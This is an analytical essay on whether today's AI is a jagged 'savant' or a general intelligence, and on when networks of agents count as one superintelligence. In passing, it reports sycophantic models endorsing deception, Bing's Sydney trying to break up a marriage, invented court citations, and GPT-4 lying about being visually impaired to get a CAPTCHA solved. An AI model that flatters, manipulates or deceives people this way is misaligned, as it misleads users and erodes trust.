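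Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases involving citations that AI had made up, up from about 200 a year earlier. Part of that rise must come from more lawyers using AI.

Sycophancy is one of three flaws in the Stanford study that grew stronger in newer models. In a separate study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or lawbreaking. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. Cheng and colleagues point out that users prefer flattering answers and come back for more, so companies have had little incentive to change them. However, OpenAI withdrew an update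 to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised even harmful ideas.

At least one bias in language models, a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient", persisted for more than three years after researchers reported it.

Schneider's example of erratic behaviour is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage in February 2023. Companies had trained away much of this behaviour by the time she wrote, but she worried that an upgrade or contact with other AI systems could bring it back. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) still lists unpredictable failure in unfamiliar situations among the field's open problems.

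Models can also still get easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's new test, Humanity's First Exam, measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score was 92.4 per cent, for a rival company's model. A very low error rate can produce this score. A model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time will get it right ten times in a row only about 90 per cent of the time. Most people would occasionally make mistakes too.

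Present models are therefore still savant systems by Schneider's definition, although milder ones than those she described. The age of the models tested matters when checking a claim about a gap. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the study came out. That is about as long as the short-lived quirks in the Stanford study lasted.

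### The word "savant"

Schneider's term apparently refers to savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, is a famous example. Calendrical savants can name the day of the week for any date across several decades or even centuries. The syndrome is widely documented but is not a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders.

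Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why many autistic people object to the concept of savant syndrome. The term replaced the insulting "idiot savant" but still encourages a stereotype of autistic people as disabled geniuses. Savant skills may be more common among autistic people than in the general population, but popular accounts exaggerate the connection. Many highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit, and some savants are not autistic. The scholar Joseph Straus recommends treating extraordinary skills as part of normal human variation, without the medical label.

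The comparison with AI is also loose, because a calendrical savant is remarkable at one thing, whereas a language model is faster and better informed than any human across thousands of subjects. The term "jagged profile" describes the same pattern of strengths and gaps without referring to a human condition.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage, and they propose a broader idea, "strange intelligence". An intelligence is strange rather than familiar to the extent that it differs from that of the people judging it, either in behaviour or in the processes that produce the behaviour. Octopuses are stranger to humans than dogs are, and AI is stranger than either because it did not evolve and has no need to find food or a mate. Calling it strange does not imply that it is worse.

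A strange intelligence should fail in unexpected places, even within fields where it otherwise excels. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify an object by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the altered images that people cannot see. Some critics infer from such errors that the programs understand nothing, but humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

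In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. The test dates from 2025, so newer models may no longer make this mistake, but her warning about inferring one ability from another applies to any system whose failures are hard to foresee.

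Chilson and Schwitzgebel see such cases as a reason to stop ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. They object to arbitrary weights and point out that the human standard keeps moving, since people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. The psychologist Howard Gardner argued that even humans have a set of separate strengths instead of one all-purpose ability. Many animals excel only at what their way of life requires. There is also no neutral way to weigh accumulated knowledge against flexible reasoning. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a graph of "intelligence" rising exponentially is flawed because it plots intelligence as a single quantity.

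Krakauer found a general factor in AI test scores, which counts against the strongest form of this view. But the factor comes from comparing models with one another, and models could rank in much the same order on every test while having a completely different pattern of strengths from people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a model is, overall, about as intelligent as a human. It is weaker against a claim of superintelligence, for which the weight given to each ability hardly matters.

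### Is a savant likelier than a superintelligence?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that hyperintelligence is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is trivial if taken literally, since hyperintelligence includes superintelligence, so they evidently mean that AI will probably remain a savant. They expect people to keep some strengths that machines cannot match as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's.

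Several gaps that once looked serious have since closed, while others have not.

| Gap | Source | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, for example the letters in a word | Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Newest models almost always count letters correctly |
| Invented references | Schneider | Almost gone from the newest models |
| Working out an unfamiliar game | ARC Prize | Closed for small games, with the right memory features |
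| Sycophancy | Schneider | Wider than before |
| Learning new tasks without losing old skills | *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* | Only partly solved |
| Manual dexterity | Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Still out of reach for a model without a capable robot |

The closed gaps make AI's current failures weaker evidence of what it will never do. A company can check millions of letter counts or game moves automatically and train on the results. Progress seems slower where practice takes months, where a task needs a body, or where users reward the flaw, but this pattern is only suggestive because it rests on a few cases. The Stanford sample also consisted of flaws that researchers had already published, so developers had a chance to correct them, and gaps that nobody has noticed may last longer.

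The prediction also has a logical weakness. A different architecture is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but those abilities can all be above the human level. A system that was slightly better than the best negotiators and a billion times faster than anyone at arithmetic would be very strange, but it could still be a superintelligence.

Cars have nothing like a horse's legs and are faster than horses on any road, but horses are still better on rocky hillsides. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right that AI will likewise remain worse than humans in some domains. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so a superintelligence could still have a few such gaps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction holds only if the remaining human advantages are numerous or important, which an argument from architecture alone cannot establish.

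### Three meanings of "general"

Whether a savant system counts as general depends on which of three things the word means.

| Meaning of "general" | Question to ask | Can a savant system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Combining domains | Does it bring together material from many fields? | Yes, and the leading chatbots do |
| Outperforming people | Does it far exceed humans in virtually all domains? | No, while it has serious deficits across important domains |
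| Completing a project | Can it carry through the whole project in question? | Sometimes, depending on the project and the help available |

When Schneider calls chatbots general intelligences, she means that they combine domains. A domain-general superintelligence must also outperform people. Completing a project is evidence of generality only if the project needs several kinds of ability, as founding a company or running a clinical trial does. Stockfish can complete the project of winning a chess game without being general.

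These distinctions help with an apparent contradiction in Schneider's paper. She defines a savant system by its significant deficits and a superintelligence as an AI that outsmarts humans in every way, but she also writes that "a savant system could achieve superintelligence". No system can fit both descriptions at once. The sentence makes sense if it describes a change over time, as a child can become an adult. Schneider supports this reading when she suggests that present chatbots may be ancestors or components of more advanced systems.

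Suppose normal adults score 50 each for mathematics, memory and persuasion. A savant system scores 95, 40 and 15. Its average is also 50, but it does not resemble a normal adult. A later version scores 99, 85 and 80. It now outperforms normal adults in all three, so it is no longer a savant. If it also outperformed them in virtually every other domain, and the margins were large enough, it would be a superintelligence. The system never had the profile of a strict AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top has passed the three-quarter mark but not necessarily on the same path, though they doubt that intelligence has a well-defined summit.

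### Are present models already general?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They claim that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They compare AI with individual people, none of whom can do everything, and require breadth across domains and solid performance within them.

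Chen and colleagues consider three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models meet the first two tiers, and they do not require the highest because hardly any humans reach it. AI has since moved towards that tier in mathematics, with results such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

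Chen and colleagues also answer the common objection that language models have no bodies. They reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. This is a good answer if the subject is intelligence, though Hawking had grown up with a working body and learned from it. They answer another common objection, about hallucination, by saying that people have false memories and cognitive biases. That reply is weaker, because an ordinary adult with a bad memory rarely invents a detailed court case with quotations.

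In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes the simpler argument that AI became general when language models acquired in-context learning, the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the input. He compares this change to the arrival of ENIAC, an early general-purpose computer, in 1945. Computers have become enormously faster since then, but he regards that as a difference of degree. He considers it pointless to argue over where on the curve of AI progress AGI begins.

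Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also suggested that some models have reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's coding ability. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, which makes agreement less likely.

Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, call current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* gives more specific reasons: present systems need far more experience than people on most tasks, forget old tasks as they learn new ones, misjudge how reliable their own answers are, and depend on humans to adapt them when conditions change. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games make the point about experience partly out of date, but those games are short, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read.

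*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a reply in *Nature*, objects that models may pass behavioural tests by pattern matching instead of real thought. This would matter a great deal if pattern matching failed on new problems. Where models keep solving new problems, the objection is about how they solve them, but the usual definitions of superintelligence refer only to performance.

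Much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "general". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Agüera y Arcas's claim about range and Genewein and colleagues' claim about level can both be true of the same model.

People also disagree about how much the remaining gaps matter. Chen and colleagues are right that a general intelligence need not be perfect, but most adults can spend a year in a new job and get steadily better at it, and it is doubtful that a model with fixed weights and a file of notes can do the same. Current models clearly combine abilities from many domains, but whether they are AGI depends largely on how much weight one gives to this kind of long-term learning. They are not yet superintelligences, because long-term learning and physical skill matter in too many domains for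 gaps in them to count as minor exceptions.

### A test for gaps

An evaluator can't tell what a system can accomplish from a list of its gaps alone. For each project, the evaluator should ask whether the project needs the missing ability and, if so, whether the system could learn it in time, use a tool instead or get people to supply it.

Suppose a town asks an AI system to produce a walking guide to its oldest trees. The work has five stages, and the guide succeeds only if all five go well.

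| Stage | Chance of success alone | Chance with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the trees in historical records | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Write the descriptions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plan the walking routes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Design the pages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Confirm that each tree is still standing | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| **Whole project** | **about 5%** | **about 77%** |

If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of the five stages' chances. Working alone, the system has a chance of 0.99⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.048, because it has only old street photographs and nearly always fails to notice when somebody has felled a tree. If it recruits volunteers to visit the trees, the chance rises to 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 0.77.

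Without help, the system will almost certainly fail to complete the project, even though its scores on the five stages average 80 per cent. Perfecting the four stages it already does well would raise its overall chance of success only from 4.8 to 5 per cent. The volunteers raise that chance greatly without making the system any more intelligent.

The result also depends on whether the system can try again. If it could make ten independent attempts at the last stage, recognise a success and lose nothing by failing, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of completing the project alone. A gap is more serious when the system has only one attempt or when nobody notices the failure. If the town wanted only a history of its trees, the system could skip the last stage and would succeed 96 per cent of the time.

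Tools can fill some gaps almost completely. A short program counts the letters in a word perfectly, and a search of a legal database exposes an invented court case. Other gaps require help from people. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. People can refuse, misunderstand the request or do the work badly, so the volunteers' success rate in the example is 0.80 and not 1.

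A gap that affects every stage of a task is harder to fill than a gap at one stage. If a system makes an unnoticed mistake in 5 per cent of its steps, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time, and a helper would have to check all twenty to find the errors. Sycophancy is particularly awkward because the person who could correct a flattering answer often wanted to hear it.

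How much credit the system deserves for outside help depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone estimating what the system could get done should count every tool and every person it could realistically enlist. Someone deciding whether it is a superintelligence should count the tools it always has, but not abilities that people supply. Otherwise a mediocre system with a large budget could qualify by hiring experts. The same rule must apply to the humans in the comparison, who also use databases and delegate work.

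## Judging whether many connected systems amount to one

An AI system can fill many of its gaps by calling on other AI systems. A language model that plays chess badly can pass the position to an engine, and a model that can't read X-rays can send one to a program that can. With enough such connections, a network might work in almost every domain even though each member has serious gaps. Whether the network is a superintelligence depends on how much it can do and whether it is one system.

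### Bostrom's two rulings on organisations

Bostrom's 1998 definition allows for a set of networked computers but excludes companies and the scientific community, although all of them are networks. His discussion of hardware helps explain the difference. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer could perform 1.5 trillion operations a second. One project aimed to reach 10 trillion by having a hundred thousand volunteers install a screen saver that lent their computers to a central machine. Bostrom thought a huge brain simulation might one day run across the internet in this way. The computers would then jointly run one mind, as neurons do, whereas the members of a company already have minds and the company has none of its own.

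He excludes organisations because they are not intellects and because a single human brain often does better. The second reason may not apply to machines. Scientists need months to consult each other, but a network of AI agents could choose one agent to speak for it, and that agent could consult ten thousand others between sentences. That would leave only the first reason, and the definition includes no criteria for what counts as an intellect.

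Bostrom's 2014 book introduces "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, is vastly better than that of any existing cognitive system. Unlike under the 1998 definition, the whole does not have to be an intellect. Companies still don't qualify, but now because they don't perform well enough, rather than because they are the wrong kind of thing. According to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, they are strong examples of collective intelligence, but Bostrom reserves the new term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. A network of AI agents that far outperformed every existing organisation would clearly qualify under the 2014 definition but might not under the 1998 one.

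The book also describes speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, explains that a collective does best at tasks that divide into parts. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. Bostrom expected each form to be able to build the others eventually, so they would differ only in what they can do directly. This is similar to the difference between a system's present skills and those it could learn.

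An organisation can be much cleverer than its members when it plans but no cleverer when it has to react. The guide also gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a Target shop, where the company reacts no faster than the employee who notices. The company's greater intelligence went into the procedures that put the employee there, which its managers may have worked out over months or years.

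### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that general ability does not require a general mind. He describes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones.

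Suppose a hospital wants software that detects a faulty wheelchair motor from its sound, and no such service exists. One AI service interprets the request and asks the hospital what counts as a fault. Another suggests a design, and others train and test the detector. Once the hospital is using it, other services monitor its performance, collect complaints and produce upgrades. The collection of services has gained a skill, although no single service needed the ability to learn everything. The finished detector does not need to be able to learn at all. Drexler points out that self-driving cars can work like this, with a central developer learning from millions of miles of driving a day and sending the results to every car.

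A collection of this kind can be general from the point of view of a customer, who asks for something and gets it. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive" because it would cover nearly all the tasks people want done. To achieve this coverage, the coordinating software has to match tasks to services. One method Drexler suggests is to represent both as points in a mathematical space and send each task to the services closest to it.

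Matching a problem to a specialist service is not enough when the problem spans several fields, such as the possible lawsuit over illness near a factory. Ten specialist services can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a person or system has to combine their results. The generality of the whole collection therefore depends heavily on the services that coordinate the specialists and combine their work.

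Drexler also argues that the collection need not be an agent with goals of its own. His example of a safe service with very broad knowledge is translation. A superb translator might need to understand psychology, history and geophysics, but it uses this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then the job is over. Economists model a rational agent as one that acts to maximise a single score, called its utility. Drexler replies that a group of such agents need not maximise any single score, for several reasons:

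- There is no standard way to add up the preferences of different agents.
- Agents that each act rationally can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another available one.
- A client can set services against each other, for example by having one propose a design and another look for flaws in it.
- A client can also choose which service to talk to, including a competitor of the one that gave the last answer. Nobody can do this with a single agent.

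These points show that a collection of services does not have to behave as one agent, but it still might. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that competitive pressure could produce one without anyone intending it.

Drexler has since acknowledged that language models do not fit part of his account. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also concluded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. He still considers the services model a good description of how people use AI, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and connect them to other software.

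In 2019 one could assume that a translation service could do nothing else. Today a translation service and a legal service may be the same model with different instructions, each able to do the other's work. In that case, they are separate because of how people have set them up, which matters when counting systems.

### The global brain

Schneider thinks that AI services are likely to merge into something more unified than Drexler's collection. Her global brain argument has four premises:

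1. AI keeps improving until there is at least one hyperintelligence, which may be either a savant system or a superintelligence.
2. At least one hyperintelligence is a global brain. It has an integrated presence on the internet on a global scale, it includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and it is a complex adaptive system.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of this system, which means that they both send information to it and receive information from it.
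4. If the other three premises are true, these people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who "wire in" become part of a global brain. A phone and a social media account are enough, without a brain implant. The platform's software learns from what a user watches and changes what it shows, which changes what the user does. By contrast, a camera that only sends pictures of a beach would be a one-way node.

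Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. In January 2025 she expected the second to become true within five to ten years, if it wasn't already. She can't be sure whether it already is, because governments may run secret systems that draw on public ones.

The second premise depends on integration, and she gives six marks of AI services that are causally integrated:

- Each service does something different for the larger system.
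- The larger system gathers and delivers information, often for a further purpose such as profit.
- The services work together fairly smoothly.
- They share resources, such as databases and language models.
- They respond to each other in real time and adapt to shared information.
- Central goals and decisions guide their development.

Her main example is Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose search, email, maps, translation and document services have become increasingly connected. She expects companies to keep connecting their services because customers like products that work together, such as a car that connects to its owner's phone. Linking many narrow services takes software with more general abilities, so in her view connecting them encourages the development of general AI.

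The six marks are a sensible test of integration, but they do not measure intelligence. An airline's software for bookings, baggage and crew schedules could have all six, yet nobody would call it a superintelligence. The software has distinct parts, a shared database and a central owner, and a delay in one part changes the plans in another.

In Schneider's definition, a complex adaptive system can behave in ways that are hard to predict from its parts. Its elements learn, control is at least partly decentralised, and the system responds to changes inside and outside itself. It also organises itself without needing an outside stimulus. Economies and flocks of birds are examples. Philosophers call this unexpected behaviour weak emergence, meaning that the facts about the whole are surprising given the rules that govern the parts, but possible to derive from them. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek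 run by OpenAI, for instance, teams of AI agents began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over their opponents.

Schneider also uses the idea of "dissolvence", the loss of freedom that accompanies emergence. Cells that join a multicellular organism can no longer do everything a free-living cell can, and the organism becomes more efficient as a result. Dissolvence is a more useful sign of unity than surprising behaviour, because a crowd can surprise people without being a single entity. If a software agent gives up options it would otherwise have taken for the benefit of the network, there is some reason to regard it as part of a larger whole.

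Under Schneider's working definition, a global brain must be integrated, complex and hyperintelligent. It must also draw on a significant amount of the internet's content and have many of the capacities of a human brain, such as attention, memory and prediction. It may pursue its own goals, or it may be "leashed in", meaning that an organisation controls it.

Schneider's fourth premise, that exchanging information with a system makes someone part of it, is the weakest. A driver is a dynamical node if her phone reports her speed to a navigation service and she then follows its directions. But railway passengers also influence the timetable by buying tickets and then plan their days around it, and few people would say that passengers are parts of the railway. Schneider can define "part" broadly enough to make the premise true, but then being part of a global brain is less remarkable than it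 sounds. The argument also doesn't establish that a superintelligence exists, because a savant system is enough to satisfy the first premise.

### Finding where a network begins and ends

Schneider describes a "network identification problem" that affects every claim about networks. One app can serve several AI networks at once, and each network may do something different with the app's data. The networks overlap, and some of their members may be secret. A user may therefore not know which system she belongs to, or even how many, and experts may not know either.

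An evaluator could try to draw a system's boundary where communication becomes less frequent. Suppose five shopping agents exchange 900 messages a minute with each other and 100 with outside software, so 90 per cent of their traffic is internal. Half of the outside messages go to a payment service, which also exchanges 9,950 messages a minute with thousands of other shops. If the evaluator counts the payment service as part of the system, the internal traffic becomes 950 messages out of 10,950, or about 9 per cent.

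The payment service is outside the system if we judge by traffic, but inside it if we judge by dependence, because the five agents can't sell anything without it. Both answers are reasonable, and measuring the traffic more accurately would not settle which is correct.

As with outside help for a single system, where to draw the boundary should probably depend on the purpose of the assessment. An estimate of what the agents can accomplish should include the payment service. A judgement about what acts as a unit should include only the members that make decisions together, and this second boundary is the relevant one for calling something an intellect. The boundary should also stay the same throughout an assessment. Otherwise an assessor could credit a network with both the abilities of the whole internet and the unity of five agents.

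### Patchwork AGI

Schneider's argument starts with a hyperintelligence and spreads outwards through the internet. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, begin with agents that are not even AGI. They suggest that AGI, which they define as the ability to perform any task that humans routinely can, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills and tools. Their example is a financial report:

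1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four agents could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues think similar arrangements could spread to more and more tasks, with each job going to the agent that has the best skills or tools for it. If no single agent is good enough, the network can divide the task further or have several agents work on it together.

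Agents from different developers can cooperate only if they can communicate. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents advertise their skills and hand over tasks. Connecting 50 agents to 200 tools individually could take up to 10,000 separate pieces of software, but with a common standard each agent and tool needs only one, for a total of 250.

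Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument. The most capable models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for many specialised agents. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains costly. If that cost falls almost to zero, the network's complexity could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. General ability could also arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, even if no individual agent has improved. It might also emerge without an orchestrator, because agents could find and buy each other's skills in a market.

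Nobody would launch a patchwork AGI on a particular day, so it could be hard to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains.
- The most capable teams of agents handle increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Stable groups with heavy communication form inside the network and act as lasting "intelligence cores".

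The sign based on unsolved tasks can mislead, because an agent may fail for lack of a tool rather than lack of intelligence. In the financial example, Agent A might be able to write the whole report if it had a search engine and permission to run code. The team's extra ability would then come from access that B and D were given and A was not. In a fair test, each member has all the team's tools when it attempts the task alone.

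The argument also depends on how weak individual agents are. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could complete software tasks that take people less than three hours. By late 2026 the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more a single agent can do, the less need there is for a patchwork, at least for tasks within that agent's reach. Cost is still a reason to use a patchwork, because a business won't pay for the best model to sort its invoices.

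Some members of the patchwork might be human. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea trivial, because a network that can consult human experts on everything can do whatever humans do. They would still accept a mixed network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only narrow, specialised or physical tasks. This is a reasonable description of who is in charge, but the network still relies on human skills for the tasks that people do.

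### Group agents

Genewein and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a well-organised group can be an agent whose beliefs and aims differ from its members'. A corporation staffed entirely by AI would be an example.

A voting puzzle known as the discursive dilemma shows how a group can have beliefs of its own. Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether a bridge is safe to reopen. It is safe only if the steel and the foundations are both sound.

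| | Is the steel sound? | Are the foundations sound? | Is the bridge safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the steel and the foundations separately and then draw the logical conclusion, the group declares the bridge safe, although two of its three members think it is dangerous. Predicting what the group will do therefore requires knowing its procedure as well as its members' opinions. In this limited sense, the group has a view of its own, which does not require consciousness.

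Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to have advantages over human ones. People exchange information slowly, so large organisations need many layers of management, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Copies of the same model could also directly share their experience and even the resulting updates to their shared weights. Such a group might organise itself like one enormous team, while others might behave more like markets, in which prices determine who does what.

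Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence without having to separate individuals from groups. In their view, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances of a model, and whatever it consists of, it must outperform large groups of human experts. This definition works well if the only question is what AI can achieve. It is less helpful for distinguishing a network with a single aim from a marketplace of rivals that achieves the same things. One could bargain with the network that has a single aim, but nobody could speak for the whole marketplace.

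### When a team does better than one agent

Groups can outperform their members by dividing the work. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* calls this aggregation and gives the example of a large accounting firm, which can do more work than one accountant. Human groups also benefit from diversity, because a chemist and a lawyer know different things. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel. Their specialisation is often superficial, since developers tell one copy of a model to act as a chemist and another as a lawyer, but both copies have the same knowledge. Whether a group of identical language models can achieve more than the sum of its members is an open research question.

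AI teams have produced impressive results, for example in the search for new uses for existing drugs, but these results do not show that a team was necessary. One agent might have done as well with the same tools and the same amount of computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent work on larger teams suggests that the benefit depends on how easily the task divides and how the team is organised, and that a faster result has to be weighed against the total computation used.

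#### Coordination costs

A calculation shows why the task matters so much. Suppose an agent needs 100 hours for a project. Twenty of those hours go to steps that must happen in order, and any number of agents can share the other 80. In the last column of the table, each agent in a team also adds one hour of coordination.

| Agents | Speed-up without coordination costs | Speed-up with coordination costs |
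|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Even if coordination took no time, a million agents would finish no more than five times as fast as one, because the 20 hours of steps that must be done in order would remain. When coordination does take time, the fastest team has about nine agents, and a hundred agents are slower than one working alone. AI agents can probably coordinate faster than people, which would raise the best team size but would not shorten the ordered steps.

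A human example is the chess game Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves, though he found it very hard work. The crowd evidently played much better than most of its members could have alone, but its size did not make up for the difference in quality. Chess moves also have to be made in order, which leaves little scope for dividing the work.

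In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported counting the discoveries on four lists of major advances and finding that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, which would suggest that very large groups waste most of their effort. Others replied that scientists had made the easy discoveries first. One who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the one before. The count is also doubtful evidence, because people who compile lists of great discoveries may pick a similar number from each period however much science produces. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a thousand times as many AI researchers would make a thousand times as many discoveries.

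#### Shared errors

Copies of one model share its mistakes. Suppose five agents each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, and the team adopts the majority's answer. The table shows how often the team is right, depending on how many mistakes the agents share.

| Agents' mistakes | Five agents | A million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Completely independent | 94% | almost 100% |
| Half shared by all | 89% | 90% |
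| All shared | 80% | 80% |

If every agent gets the same tenth of the questions wrong for the same reason, adding more votes cannot raise the team's accuracy above 90 per cent. Worse, the agents will agree on the wrong answers, so their unanimity will look like strong confirmation.

Tomašev and colleagues list similarity between copies as an advantage, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. They are probably right, but similarity also makes copies less useful for checking each other's work. A developer can add agents built on different models to make errors more independent, though this makes coordination harder. Even then, models trained on much the same internet text are likely to share some errors.

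#### Is the model in the middle doing the work?

In many teams, one general-purpose model reads the request, plans the work, writes instructions for the others and combines the results. This model may have most of the ability, while the rest of the network adds little. Evaluators can check this by changing one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The team against the central model with its usual tools | The total gain from the network |
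| The team against the central model with all the team's tools and the same computing budget | The gain from having several agents |
| Specialist members against copies of the central model | The value of the specialists |
| A strong central model against a weak one | The importance of the centre |

Suppose a team of connected AI systems completes 80 of 100 projects. Its central model, working alone, completes 45 with its usual tools and 76 with all the team's tools and computing budget. Of the 35 projects that the team adds to the original 45, 31 come from the extra tools and budget, and only 4 from working as a team. Describing this as general ability that emerged from a network of specialists would be misleading. That description would be much more accurate if the central model completed only 46 projects with the extra resources.

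A general model with a hundred good tools and a true patchwork of specialised systems could both be very capable. If they have the same success rate, they are equally useful, and an assessment of what AI can do should treat them alike. Removing the central model would eliminate almost all of the first system's general ability, but in the patchwork another agent might be able to take over the coordination.

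### A checklist for unity

Evaluators can ask four questions to judge whether a set of systems amounts to one. Each question has a rough practical test, and each answer is a matter of degree.

| Question | Practical test |
|---|---|
| Do the members share a goal? | Change the goal in one place and see whether the others change what they do, even at some cost to their own tasks |
| Does information flow between them? | Give one member a fact and see whether another uses it when it becomes relevant |
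| How broad is their joint skill? | Set problems that need several domains at once |
| Can they act as a unit? | Create a disagreement and see whether the group settles it and keeps to the decision |

The list includes joint breadth because the question is whether the members amount to one *general* system. The other three questions concern only unity, so even a very narrow system can pass them.

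| | Unconnected web services | Orchestrated team writing a financial report | A million copies serving separate users | A million copies on one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | No | Yes, set by the request | Only in their training | Yes |
| Information flow | None | Yes, mostly through the orchestrator | None between conversations | Yes, and potentially very fast |
| Joint breadth | A long list of separate skills | Financial analysis | That of one copy | Roughly that of one copy |
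| Acting as a unit | No | Yes, until the report is finished | No | Yes, if the coordination works |
| **Result** | **Many narrow systems** | **One fairly narrow system** | **Many general systems** | **One general system** |

The internet has thousands of specialised programs, such as chess engines, spam filters, book recommenders and route-finders, but adding more unconnected programs does not create a general system. If a traveller finds a restaurant with one program and translates its menu with another, it is the traveller who combines the results. If a company links its services in the way Schneider describes, they may pass the tests for information flow and a shared goal, but their joint breadth still depends on whether they can solve problems that none of them was made for.

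The orchestrated team of agents that writes the financial report is one system for as long as the job lasts, because the agents share a task, exchange what they find, and have an orchestrator that can settle disagreements. The team is not a general system, because it does a single kind of work. An orchestrator that could assemble a new team for any request would come much closer to being general, and the relevant system would then be the orchestrator together with all the agents it could reliably call on. To be a superintelligence, that larger system would also have to far exceed people in virtually every domain, and being unified does not guarantee that.

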